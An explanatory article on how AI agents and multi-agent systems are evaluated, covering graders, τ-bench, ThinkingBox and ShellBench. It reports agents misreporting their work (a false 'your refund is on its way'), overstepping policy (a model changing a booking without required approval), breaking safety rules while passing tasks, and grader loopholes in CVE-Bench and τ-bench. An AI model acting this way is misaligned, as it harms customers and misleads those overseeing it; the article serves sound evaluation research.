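# Evaluating task completion and hallucinated actions in multi-agent AI systems

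## What is an agent system, and what happens when one is tested?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads some text, calls software to look something up or change something, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it stops. Because an agent can alter a database, a file system or a website, a test has to check what it did as well as what it said. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages, usually in the hope that they will divide the work or catch one another's mistakes. Some researchers report that these systems complete more tasks than a single agent, or take fewer mistaken actions. A flight booking example will introduce most of the terms needed to judge those reports.

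### The parts of a test

The model produces text, so it cannot access a database on its own. The software around it, called the harness, supplies instructions, a list of tools, some memory of what has happened so far and a rule for when to stop. A tool is a named function, such as one that cancels a booking, and a tool call is a structured request to run that function with particular arguments. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, and someone can inspect its state afterwards.

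*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI developer Anthropic, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A score therefore never reflects the model alone. The guide also distinguishes the agent's harness from the evaluation harness, the separate software that assigns tasks, records every step and adds up the grades.

A task is one problem with a starting situation and a criterion of success. An episode, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one attempt at a task. Evaluators usually run several episodes per task because a model's output varies between runs. The trajectory is the full record of an episode, with every action and result in order. A grader then scores the episode. The grader may be a program, a second language model or a person, and any of these can score an episode incorrectly.

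A grader can examine the trajectory or the state in which the agent left the environment. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked". That sentence is part of the trajectory, but the grader has to check the airline's database to find out whether a reservation exists.

### A customer wants to cancel a flight

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) built around customer service. The database for its airline half contains 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and neither the agent nor the customer sees it directly. The agent has 13 tools, six of which change the database. Another language model plays the customer, following a hidden instruction that describes the customer's identity and goal. The simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

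The agent also gets a policy document, which includes the rules on cancelling. Anyone may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Business passengers may always cancel. Otherwise, a passenger needs travel insurance and must be cancelling for a reason it covers, which is health or weather.

Now take an invented customer under these rules. She bought a basic economy ticket two weeks ago, without insurance. Her plans have changed and she wants her money back. For her, the fare is non-refundable. The agent can look up the booking with `get_reservation_details`, cancel it with `cancel_reservation`, or refuse in a message. (It can also pass her to a human, but the policy reserves that for requests outside the agent's scope, and this one is squarely inside it.)

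τ-bench enforces some of its rules in code. For example, the agent gets an error if it tries to charge a payment method missing from the customer's profile. But the code does not enforce the cancellation rules. The policy tells the agent that "The API does not check these" (the API is the interface through which the tools reach the database), so a wrongful cancellation goes through. The policy also requires the agent to get an explicit yes from the customer before changing anything, but a customer who wants a refund will say yes.

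### The loop, step by step

The agent begins with the policy and the customer's opening request. It asks for her user ID, booking number and reason, as the policy requires, and she answers. It then calls `get_reservation_details`, and the database returns the record, which shows a basic economy booking with no insurance, created two weeks ago. The harness adds the record to everything the agent has read so far, and the model rereads all of it before choosing its next action.

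That next move has two parts. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), a study of why single agents fail, splits a change to a booking into judging whether the rules permit it and carrying it out. An agent can get either part wrong, and the two errors need different remedies.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop in a compact notation. With the environment's state made explicit, as Yao and colleagues do for their database, it becomes

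$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad (s_{t+1}, o_t) = T(s_t, a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the history available to the agent at step $t$, and $h_0$ is the task as first stated. The model $\pi$ turns that history into an action $a_t$. The environment $T$ takes its current state $s_t$ and the action, and returns a new state and an observation $o_t$. The sign $\oplus$ means that the action and observation are appended to the history, which forms the history for the next step.

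The agent sees the history $h$ but never the state $s$. Looking up the booking lengthens the history but doesn't change the state ($s_{t+1} = s_t$), while cancelling the booking changes both. When $h$ exceeds the amount of text the model can read at once, the harness cuts some of it, so late in a long conversation the agent may no longer have the line about insurance that it read earlier.

When the action is a message to the customer, the observation is the customer's reply. The simulated customer samples new wording in each run, so the same agent can produce quite different trajectories on the same task, even though τ-bench's database always responds to a given call in the same way. The loop ends when the customer closes the conversation or the agent reaches a limit, which Yao and colleagues set at 30 actions.

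### Four endings

Suppose the episode ends in one of four ways. The agent may read the record and correctly tell the customer that she can't cancel this fare. It may cancel the booking and truthfully tell her so. It may greet her and promise to look into it, but do nothing useful before the harness cuts it off. Or it may write "your refund is on its way" without having cancelled or refunded anything.

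| Ending | Booking in the database | Task completed? | Erroneous change? | Report to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal | Stands | Yes | No | True |
| Wrongful cancellation | Cancelled | No | Yes | True |
| No action at all | Stands | No | No | None |
| "Your refund is on its way" | Stands | No | No | False |

The booking remains in place in three of the four rows. A program that compared only the final database with the correct one would pass all three: the correct refusal, the silent agent and the false promise. Counting erroneous changes has the same weakness, because it detects only the cancellation. Checking whether the agent's report is true detects the fourth ending but misses the second, where the agent accurately reported a cancellation it should never have made.

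There are therefore three things to measure. The first is completion, or whether the required result came about. In this case, the booking should stand and the customer should know why. The second is action, or whether the agent did anything along the way that it should not have done. The third is the report, or whether what the agent told people matches the actual state of the environment. Failures also differ in the harm they cause, since the wrongful cancellation costs the airline a fare, while the false promise leaves a customer waiting for money that nobody has sent.

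The measurements can also disagree in the other direction. For example, the agent might refuse correctly but then send her a $100 travel certificate as consolation, which the policy doesn't entitle her to. A check on the booking alone would count that episode as a success, but τ-bench would count it as a failure because it compares the whole database.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, builds the separation into its formal description. Every turn is either a tool call or a message, and the state consists of the world (the databases) and the history of everything the parties did and wrote. An evaluator can set conditions on either. Completion and wrongful changes are visible mostly in the world, while reports are recorded only in the history.

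The trajectory also shows an evaluator what kind of mistake a wrongful cancellation was, while the database looks the same whatever the reason. If the agent cancelled because it had invented an insurance policy for the customer, it acted on a fabrication, which is the core of what researchers mean by a hallucinated action.

### One loop or several

In a single-agent system, one model loop holds the whole context and takes every action. Kim and colleagues count a system as single-agent even if the model uses tools, reasons at length before acting, or criticises and revises its own drafts, because all of that happens inside one loop. A multi-agent system has two or more loops with separate contexts, so information one agent has read reaches another only if something passes it on.

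It's simpler to treat the simulated customer as part of the environment, although by that definition it looks like a second agent. Barres and colleagues even give theirs tools, so that in a telephone-support task the customer can switch airplane mode on and off. They grant that the pair could count as a multi-agent system, but the score still depends on how well the agent under test gets information from the customer and gets the problem solved.

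Kim and colleagues compare four ways of connecting several agents, which *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) describes in plain language. In one, the independent design, agents work in parallel without communicating, and an aggregator merges their results. On the flight task, three agents might each read the booking and recommend an answer, and the aggregator would choose the majority answer. This works for recommendations, but if each agent can also use the cancellation tool, one mistaken agent can cancel the flight before the aggregator compares their answers.

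In a centralized system, an orchestrator assigns tasks to worker agents and combines their results. For example, one worker fetches the booking, another reads the fare rules, and the orchestrator decides. A decentralized system has no orchestrator, so the agents read one another's conclusions over several rounds of debate and try to reach a consensus. A hybrid system keeps the orchestrator but also lets workers consult each other directly, so the worker reading the fare rules could ask the one with the booking about insurance.

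All of this requires model calls and messages. Let $k$ be the most steps an agent takes in a round of work, $n$ the number of agents below any orchestrator, $r$ the number of rounds the orchestrator runs and $d$ the number of debate rounds. The table below shows the orders of growth given by Kim and colleagues, read as rough counts. The last column uses $k = 10$, $n = 3$ and $r = d = 2$.

| Arrangement | Model calls | Messages between agents | Example |
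|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | $k$ | 0 | 10 calls, 0 messages |
| Independent with aggregator | $nk + 1$ | 1 | 31 calls, 1 message |
| Debating peers | $dnk + 1$ | $dn$ | 61 calls, 6 messages |
| Orchestrator with workers | $rnk + r$ | $rn$ | 62 calls, 6 messages |
| Hybrid | $rnk + r$, plus peer exchanges | $rn$, plus peer requests | over 62 calls, over 6 messages |

These are upper limits, and an agent that finishes early makes fewer calls. Still, a small team can easily make six times as many calls as a single agent. Messages between agents can also lose information, because each one is a summary. A worker that has read the full booking record might report "economy ticket, customer wants to cancel" to the orchestrator without mentioning that the booking has no insurance, and the orchestrator would then decide without a fact it needed. A single agent has the record in its own history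 until the harness trims it. The advantage of a team is that an orchestrator or a peer can question a bad decision before it reaches the database.

### What would show that the design is the cause?

It is still an open question which of these effects is stronger. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, write that the field lacks a principled framework for determining when a team helps, how many agents it should have, or whether it outperforms a single agent. Yet researchers have reported favourable results for many individual designs. When they report that a multi-agent design completes more tasks or hallucinates fewer actions, what would show that the design caused the improvement?

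Suppose the airline replaces its one agent with an orchestrator, a worker that reads bookings and a worker that checks fare rules, and wrongful cancellations fall by half. Splitting the work among agents may have caused the drop, but there are other possible explanations. The rule-checker has a new prompt that spells out the cancellation policy, and the old agent might have done just as well with the same instructions. The team also makes several times as many model calls as the old agent was allowed. An engineer may have moved the fare check into the cancellation tool during the same week. Or the sample may have been small and the second batch of customers easier by chance.

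Kim and colleagues make this complaint about earlier comparisons in general, saying that the systems differed in prompts, tools or computing budgets, so nobody could tell what the arrangement of agents had contributed. The published version of their work, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes holding those things constant and varying only the coordination structure and the capability of the model. The same difficulty arises outside teams of agents. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers of coding agents who see a benchmark score move by a few percentage points and have no idea why.

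Even when the design does reduce wrongful cancellations, the system may not be better overall. A rule-checker that rejects every request prevents all wrongful cancellations, but it also refuses a passenger who fell ill and had paid for insurance. Song and colleagues class that refusal as a rule violation, just like a cancellation the policy forbids.

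## How is it decided that an agent completed its task?

Comparing the airline's old agent with its new team requires a rule for which episodes count as completed. Somebody has to write it before any agent runs, in a form that a program or a judge can apply to thousands of episodes. Benchmark designers mostly choose among five kinds of evidence: the state the agent left behind, the behaviour of code it wrote, a short final answer, the tool calls it made, or a reader's verdict on the episode's record. The same episode can pass on one kind and fail on another.

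### Checking what the agent left behind

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* illustrates a final-state check with the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. Before the run, the booking's list of special requests is empty and the support ticket is open. The task's writer specifies that, by the end, the booking must include the preference and the ticket must be marked solved. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the records, so earlier attempts can't affect the result. When the conversation ends, a program computes a hash of the database (a short fingerprint of its contents) and compares it with the hash of the required database. If one field is wrong, the hashes differ and the attempt fails.

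τ-bench compares databases in the same way and adds a second condition. *Tau-Bench*, an online explainer of that benchmark, writes its score as $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$. The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the required one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed, such as the right refund amount. An agent that makes the correct refund and quotes the wrong sum scores zero.

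Comparing the whole database catches changes that nobody thought to forbid, like the travel certificate in the airline example, but it requires each task to have only one correct outcome. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of this type, has 690 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings, each with a unique correct outcome. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the paper on ThinkingBox, excludes any workflow with several defensible resolutions. This keeps scoring clean, but many real requests have more than one acceptable outcome. A customer who asks for "any afternoon flight" could properly be booked on any of three or four flights.

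Other designs make the comparison less strict. Li and colleagues note that AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, runs tests on the final state that accept alternative solutions but still detect collateral changes. *Agent-Diff* (2026) grades the difference between the starting and final states of simulated business software, and gives agents the real software's interfaces.

None of these methods can detect something that leaves no record. For example, looking up a stranger's booking changes nothing in the database. Neither does sending an untrue message, which goes undetected unless the benchmark also checks messages. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in 477 of their benchmark's 507 tasks, an agent that makes the right change and then misdescribes it to the user still passes.

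### Hidden tests, short answers and expected calls

When an agent produces software, the evaluator can run it. SWE-bench gives an agent a code repository and a bug report, and the agent returns a change to the code. The grader applies the change and runs tests the agent has not seen. These include tests that failed before the change and must now pass, and tests that already passed and must still pass. The main advantage of this method is that quite different repairs can succeed, but it detects only the faults that the tests exercise.

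Terminal-Bench scores command-line work with tests run in an isolated container. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* for the second version, the score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The documentation also describes a setting that removes the tests and the reference solution from the disk until scoring, so that an agent in training cannot read the expected outputs. The setting is off by default, so readers of a score may have to ask whether the tests were hidden.

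Short-answer matching is simpler. The answer to each question in GAIA, a question set for general-purpose assistants, is a number, a few words or a short list. A program removes formatting differences and compares the agent's answer with a stored one. This works for research questions, where the agent only has to produce an answer. It can't distinguish an agent that found the answer from one that guessed it, and it doesn't work for tasks like cancelling a flight, where there is no answer to compare. Scientific measurements also need a tolerance. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026), agents operated a microscope. A sample length was accepted if it was within a millimetre of 29 mm, but a defect count had to be exactly five.

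An evaluator can also check the agent's tool calls. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard does this by requiring an exact match on the tool's name and arguments, according to the lecture notes in RLHF Book's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*. For the airline, the evaluator would write down `cancel_reservation` with the right booking number and compare the agent's call with it. This takes little work because nobody has to build a working database. However, a matching call may still have returned an error, or the agent may have made it before the customer agreed to anything.

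Matching is harder for longer tasks because many sequences of calls can do the same job. Microsoft gives the example of a test that requires four calls in a fixed order: fetch the booking, fetch the customer's profile, modify the booking, and update the ticket. An agent fails this test if it skips a redundant profile lookup or retries a lookup after a temporary error.

### Asking a judge

Some requirements can't be checked against a database field or a fixed wording. In the quiet-room task, the agent must warn the guest that the hotel can't guarantee the room, which it could phrase in many ways. ThinkingBox passes the response to a language model with one yes-or-no question, whether the response describes the preference as subject to availability. Li and colleagues add such questions to 30 of their 507 tasks, only where an essential part of the task is something the agent must communicate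 or keep confidential.

A rubric extends the idea to a list of criteria. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Li and colleagues object that existing benchmarks check only final outputs. They grade trajectories too, using 2,159 rubric items across 300 tasks, or about seven per task. A judge with a rubric can assess whether the agent explained a refusal or asked for consent before making a change, which a comparison of databases can't show. But a judge that reads only the conversation can't tell whether a promised refund exists. The judge is also a model, so it can misread a record that a program would have compared correctly.

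### How τ²-bench scores its three domains

Several of the comparisons between single agents and teams use τ²-bench, whose three domains do not share a scoring rule. Barres and colleagues define five criteria, and each task uses a subset of them. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) list which criteria apply in version 1.0.1 of the benchmark.

| Criterion | What has to be true | Where it applies in version 1.0.1 |
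|---|---|---|
| Database check | The final database matches the required one | Airline, retail |
| Communication check | The agent's messages include the required information | Airline |
| Natural-language assertions | A judge model finds that the conversation fits a written description | Retail |
| Status assertions | Functions find the required conditions in the final state, such as a working phone connection | Telecom |
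| Action matching | Every call in the reference solution appears in the trajectory | 7 of the 50 telecom tasks that Yang and Shi ran |

An episode has to meet all the criteria for its task, and otherwise scores zero.

Unlike the retail row, *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes retail scoring as a database check plus a communication check, like the airline's, with no judge. Both descriptions may be right for the release each team used. A judge model and a fixed rule can score the same conversation differently, so comparing retail scores from two papers requires knowing which criteria each one applied.

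Telecom works differently because Barres and colleagues use a program to generate its tasks from small problems. Each problem comes with three sets of functions. The first creates the fault, for example by switching on airplane mode, the second fixes it by switching airplane mode off, and the third asserts the result, such as that the phone's service is connected. Combining 15 groups of these problems gives 2,285 tasks, from which the team drew a balanced set of 114. They verified that each task's assertions hold after the full solution and that the problem remains unsolved until then, so an agent that does nothing can't satisfy the assertions.

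The airline and retail tasks lack that protection. When the correct response is to refuse, the database must end in the same state it started in.

### The cancelled flight again

The customer with the uninsured basic economy ticket has no right to cancel. The table shows the results of four separate checks on the endings described earlier, including the correct refusal that came with an unauthorised $100 certificate. These results hold if every agent except the idle one looked up the booking and the judge makes no mistakes.

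| Ending | Whole database matches | Booking still stands | Expected lookup appears | Judge: was she told the fare is non-refundable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Wrongful cancellation | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| No action at all | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| "Your refund is on its way" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Refusal plus certificate | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

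The wrongful cancellation passes the third check because action matching, as Barres and colleagues define it, requires every expected call but does not penalise extra ones. If the reference solution for a refusal is one lookup, an agent can perform that lookup, cancel the flight and still match.

No single column gives the right answer in all five rows. τ²-bench's airline rule combines the first column with a check on required information, so the result depends on what the task's author listed. If the list includes the fact that the fare is non-refundable, only the correct refusal passes. If the list is empty, the idle agent and the agent that makes a false promise also pass, which is a known defect of some tasks in the original τ-bench. Even a full list can fail to catch the false promise if the check only searches for a phrase, because an agent could write that the fare is normally non-refundable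 but that her refund is on its way. A judged assertion like those used for retail tasks could catch this if its author thought to rule out false promises.

### When the tool calls and the outcome disagree

The case for checking outcomes depends on how often failed runs look complete. Li and colleagues measured this on ThinkingBox-Bench, whose 507 invented workflows cover retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. They ran each of 12 models 20 times on every task. Of the 121,680 runs, 79,853 failed the check on the final state. They then counted how many of these failures would have looked complete to someone who saw only simpler signals.

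| Signals present in the failed run | Runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ended with a closing message and no question | 67,763 | 84.86% |
| It also made at least one call that changes records | 64,586 | 80.88% |
| The last tool response also contained no explicit error | 53,697 | 67.24% |

In all, 41,827 runs passed. Even if every one of them had shown all three signals, they would have made up only 44% of the runs that looked finished. So for this set of models, some of them weak, runs that ended cleanly after a successful change failed more often than they passed.

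In one of the failures, a traveller asks to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reports that the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It updated the room, refunded money, marked the ticket solved and told the traveller so. Its tool calls worked and its report was true, but the change broke the policy because no manager had approved it.

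The experiment shows that evidence of an agent's activity is a poor substitute for evidence of its results, but it doesn't show that checking tool calls is useless. The three signals are deliberately weak, and none of them compares a call's arguments with the expected ones. In 77.61% of the failures some field held the wrong value, and an exact match on arguments would presumably have caught many of those. The third signal also covers only the last response. When Li and colleagues labelled each failure by its most prominent fault, about 80% on average across models contained a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent never recovered. Someone reading the whole log would have found those.

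Johnson and Abshire, who work for the microscope maker Zeiss, found that a test can also fail an agent that completed its task. Their 53 tests had composite criteria, which could include a correct measurement, an expected trace of tool calls, the right files and limits on time or calls. In a comparison on 15 of the tests, single agents more often failed a trace check because they had completed the task without calling the exact tool or dividing the work as the benchmark expected. The headline pass rate counts these as agent failures.

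Trace checks can bias a comparison between one agent and several, because whoever writes them has a particular division of labour in mind, and a system organised that way will match it more easily. The characteristic failure of Johnson and Abshire's two-agent systems was exceeding the limits on time, model calls or tool calls. The composite score therefore penalised the two designs for different things, so a difference in pass rate doesn't directly measure a difference in completed work. Johnson and Abshire could separate the causes because they had recorded each component check as well as the total.

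There are still good reasons to check the steps an agent took. An agent that controls an expensive instrument should shut it down safely, even if the image it produced is good. In the airline example, the policy requires the customer's explicit consent before any change, but the final database is the same whether or not the agent obtained that consent. It is sensible to judge completion by the outcome and to check tool calls only for actions that the task itself requires or forbids. Microsoft recommends roughly this approach for ThinkingBox.

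*Beyond Task Success* (2026) grades an agent's steps without requiring a particular sequence. For each of 191 long tasks, people drew a graph of all the evidence an agent might legitimately need. The benchmark credits any call that obtains a piece of that evidence or helps the agent obtain it later. It reports the rate of useful calls separately from accuracy, so an agent that reaches the right answer by an unusual method still gets credit for the answer.

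### Partial credit

Most tasks have several conditions, and the evaluator has to decide what to do when an agent meets some of them. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the agent meets condition $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Li and colleagues multiply the conditions together, which gives an all-or-nothing score $V$. The alternative is a weighted average $W$, with a weight $w_i$ for each condition:

$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i, \qquad W = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i}.$$

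All-or-nothing scoring and averaging the share of conditions met can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose every task has five equally weighted conditions. System A meets all five on half of its tasks and none on the rest, while System B meets four out of five on every task. All-or-nothing scoring gives A 50% and B 0%, while averaging gives A 50% and B 80%. Which system a company should prefer depends on which conditions B misses. B is probably the better choice if it keeps missing a tag on the support ticket, but if it keeps missing the refund, it has never completed a task.

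Anthropic's guide recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer is better than one that fails immediately. Developers learn more from partial credit than from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives every attempt at a hard task zero and so hides any progress. All-or-nothing scoring also treats very different failures alike. After Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B further, the model left the suite booking and its payments untouched in all 20 attempts, but in one attempt it missed an expected tag. That attempt scores zero, the same as one that issues an unauthorised refund.

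The weights used for partial credit are subjective, and several easy conditions can outweigh an important one. If five conditions count equally, an agent that looks up the booking, verifies the customer, answers politely and closes the ticket but wrongly cancels the flight would score 80%. For transactions that move money, all-or-nothing is the safer default for a headline score. An evaluator who also wants partial credit can give a zero if the agent breaks any serious condition, and otherwise average the remaining conditions.

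The choice between average and all-or-nothing scoring also changes how large an improvement looks. If an agent meets each of ten conditions independently with a probability of 95%, its average score is 95%, but it meets all ten only about 60% of the time. A team of agents that raises each probability to 97% gains two points on the average and about 14 points on the all-or-nothing score. A paper that reports only one of these gains may make the team's improvement look negligible or impressive, so the component results belong next to the headline score.

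### Crashes and current scores

Evaluators also need a rule for episodes that break for technical reasons, such as a timeout at the company hosting the model. Li and colleagues count these as failures. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox*, the documentation for an adapted version of the same benchmark, reports them separately, not as failures. Yang and Shi rerun such an episode once and exclude it if it breaks again. A team of agents that makes several times as many model calls has more chances to hit such a fault, so counting crashes as failures can penalize it for faults unrelated to its decisions.

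Claude Opus 5.5 has the best ThinkingBox-Bench result in Microsoft's second post, which uses prices from 20 September 2026. It completed 67.16% of its attempts, compared with 66.50% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.36% for GPT-5.4. Its completion rate ranged from 80.97% on retail tasks to 54.28% on travel tasks. The average is also a poor measure of repeatability, since Opus 5.5 passed only 241 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts.

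Yang and Shi cite a public leaderboard score of 82.5% for Google's gemini-3-flash on τ²-bench's airline domain in October 2026, and they got 80.7% in their own run of the same model. Both scores are for a single model, and neither is a record. When the benchmark appeared in June 2025, Barres and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1 scored 56% on airline, 74% on retail and 34% on telecom.

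## When does a completion score mislead?

The idle agent that passes a refusal task is one case of a wider problem. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten popular agent benchmarks with a checklist that covers two kinds of validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that a pass shows the agent did the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks fell short on task validity, and seven on outcome validity.

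A flawed benchmark can still rank two systems correctly if its errors affect both equally. Let $p$ be the share of episodes that a system truly completes, $\alpha$ the share of its failures that the grader passes by mistake, and $\beta$ the share of its completions that the grader fails by mistake. The measured score is

$$m = (1-\beta)p + \alpha(1-p) = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)p.$$

Suppose a single agent completes 60% of its tasks and a team completes 55%. If the grader passes 20% of each system's failures and makes no other mistakes, the scores are 68% and 64%. The order is still right, though the gap shrinks from five points to four. But if the grader passes 30% of the team's failures and still 20% of the single agent's, the team scores 68.5% and appears better. Evaluators should therefore ask whether each defect could benefit one system more than the other.

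### Agents that do nothing

In some tasks in the original τ-bench, such as the cancelled flight, the agent should refuse the request and its reply doesn't have to contain any specific information. An agent that returns an empty response passes these tasks.

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that always does this passes 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks (about 7 of 115). They also tested an agent that outputs the entire database, which passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. It passed more tasks because the grader only checks whether the required information appears somewhere in the agent's messages, and that information can be as short as "4".

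An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks, while an agent that did nothing passed 38%. The GPT-4o agent could look up and change bookings, but it must have failed some tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. Some evaluators report the chance that an agent passes all of $k$ attempts at a task. This measure would widen the gap, because it falls as $k$ grows for any agent whose results vary between attempts. The do-nothing agent stays at 38% for every $k$, so it looks perfectly consistent.

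Two real systems can change rank between airline and retail tasks for the same reason. Suppose Agent A completes half of the airline tasks that require a change and passes 60% of the others, for a score of 53.8%. Agent B often stalls and completes only 30% of the changes, but it passes 95% of the other tasks, mostly by doing nothing, and scores 54.7%. On retail, where far fewer tasks reward inaction, the same agents would score about 51% and 34%. A multi-agent team that uses up its budget on discussion and then stops would have results much like Agent B's.

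Every results table should include trivial agents. They cost almost nothing to run, and if an agent that does nothing scores 38%, readers can judge a real agent's 35% against that. It is better to report tasks that require a change separately from those that don't than to subtract 38% from every score, because a real agent can fail the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes by cancelling something it shouldn't. Of the ten benchmarks in the audit, only GAIA came with results for anything like a trivial agent, which was a search engine.

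A do-nothing agent exposes mistaken passes but not mistaken failures. To find mistaken failures, an evaluator can run the reference solution through the same grader, which should score it 100%. Zhu and colleagues also recommend this kind of automatic solver.

Yang and Shi report that corrected versions of τ-bench's tasks came out later. They applied none of these corrections and ran all their baselines on a single fixed release of τ²-bench, so their comparisons are internally consistent. But a score from a corrected release isn't comparable with one from the original.

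### Weak tests and broken tasks

Software benchmarks can also mislead when their tests miss faults. This can happen even in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tests people have checked. One task was to fix how a plotting library handles missing values in the two columns of data, x and y, that it uses to fit a curve. The test only covered rows in which both values were missing. An agent passed with a repair that cleaned each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths, so the function would still break on data with a gap in only one column.

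Mistakes like this raise scores on the benchmark by only about two percentage points, but an earlier analysis that Zhu and colleagues cite found that they put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong order. Neighbouring systems often have such close scores that a small error can reverse their order if it affects one more than the other.

Their audit also found larger errors. KernelBench tests code for graphics processors on random numbers but never varies the data's shape or layout in memory. Extra tests showed that it had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, one question is how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes plus 8, and the judge model accepted it. WebArena scores were up to 5.2% too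 high.

OSWorld, which tests agents on a desktop computer, understated one leading agent's performance. Thirteen of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section relied on live websites whose layout or address had since changed, and this lowered the agent's score on that section by 28 points. If an evaluator runs two systems in the same week, both fail those tasks and their ranking is probably still valid. The ranking may be wrong if one system was tested when the benchmark was released and the other a year later, because the later system faces more broken tasks.

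Some of these faults are easy to repair. Zhu and colleagues also applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable web applications. In one type of attack, the agent makes the database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right. The grader gave credit if the pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never executed it, which inflated scores by 32.5 points. Another check recorded a success whenever something contacted a certain server, which the agent could contact directly. Blocking that route cut success rates by 10 points.

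### Passes that hide a violation

An agent can also do what the user asked but break a rule while doing it. ShellBench has 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill, which agents carry out in folders full of outdated and conflicting files. Ninety of the tasks have written criteria, 721 in all, and 381 of those concern safety. For example, an agent that reviews freight charges must not recommend paying the same charge twice. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

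*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) announced the benchmark in November, with results from 53,100 attempts by 12 models in five harnesses. Of the 26,151 attempts that were otherwise correct, 2,589 (9.9%) failed on safety, according to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026). *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the study to 19 models and 84,600 attempts. Of the 40,871 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 4,560 (11.2%) failed a safety criterion.

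A grader that checked only correctness would have passed all of those and ranked the models differently. The paper doesn't report correctness-only scores for each model, but dividing a model's pass rate by the share of its correct attempts that were also safe gives a close estimate.

| Model | Met every correctness criterion (estimate) | Passed on correctness and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 68.1% | 58.7% |
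| GPT-6 Astra | 66.8% | 62.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.4% | 61.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 66.1% | 61.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61.4% | 58.8% |

Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on correctness alone but fifth when safety is also counted. Its lead on correctness is small, and its score drops by more than nine points when safety is included, about twice the drop of any other model in the table. Leaving out a safety check can therefore reverse a comparison, and it favours systems that act less safely.

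The safety figures are unreliable. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, is also one of the models in the table. When people regraded a sample of its decisions on safety criteria, they agreed with 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 failures. Seventeen failures are too few to estimate a corrected rate, but a sizable share of the recorded violations may be the judge's mistakes.

A violation doesn't always mean that an agent did something harmful. In one task, 646 of 846 attempts failed a criterion that requires a plan to cover a child's school pickup, and an answer can fail it just by not mentioning the pickup. The freight criterion, which 340 of 846 attempts failed, is closer to what most people would call unsafe. Koc and colleagues don't measure how severe the failures are, so the 11.2% is the rate of broken requirements, whether or not they were harmful.

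ShellBench's strictness can also make agents look less able than they are. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right place, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed solely because the note didn't name the files that settled the budget and timing. The user had asked for those file names, so the failures are legitimate, but someone who only wants to know where to eat would put the success rate at 98% instead of 26%. A rule like this could plausibly lower a multi-agent team's score, since the agent that writes the note may have seen only another agent's summary of the files.

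### The simulated customer

τ-bench and its successors have another source of error, because a language model plays the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The table gives the average of three runs and the standard deviation between them.

| Model playing the customer | Success rate of the same agent |
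|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% ± 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% ± 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% ± 3.5 |

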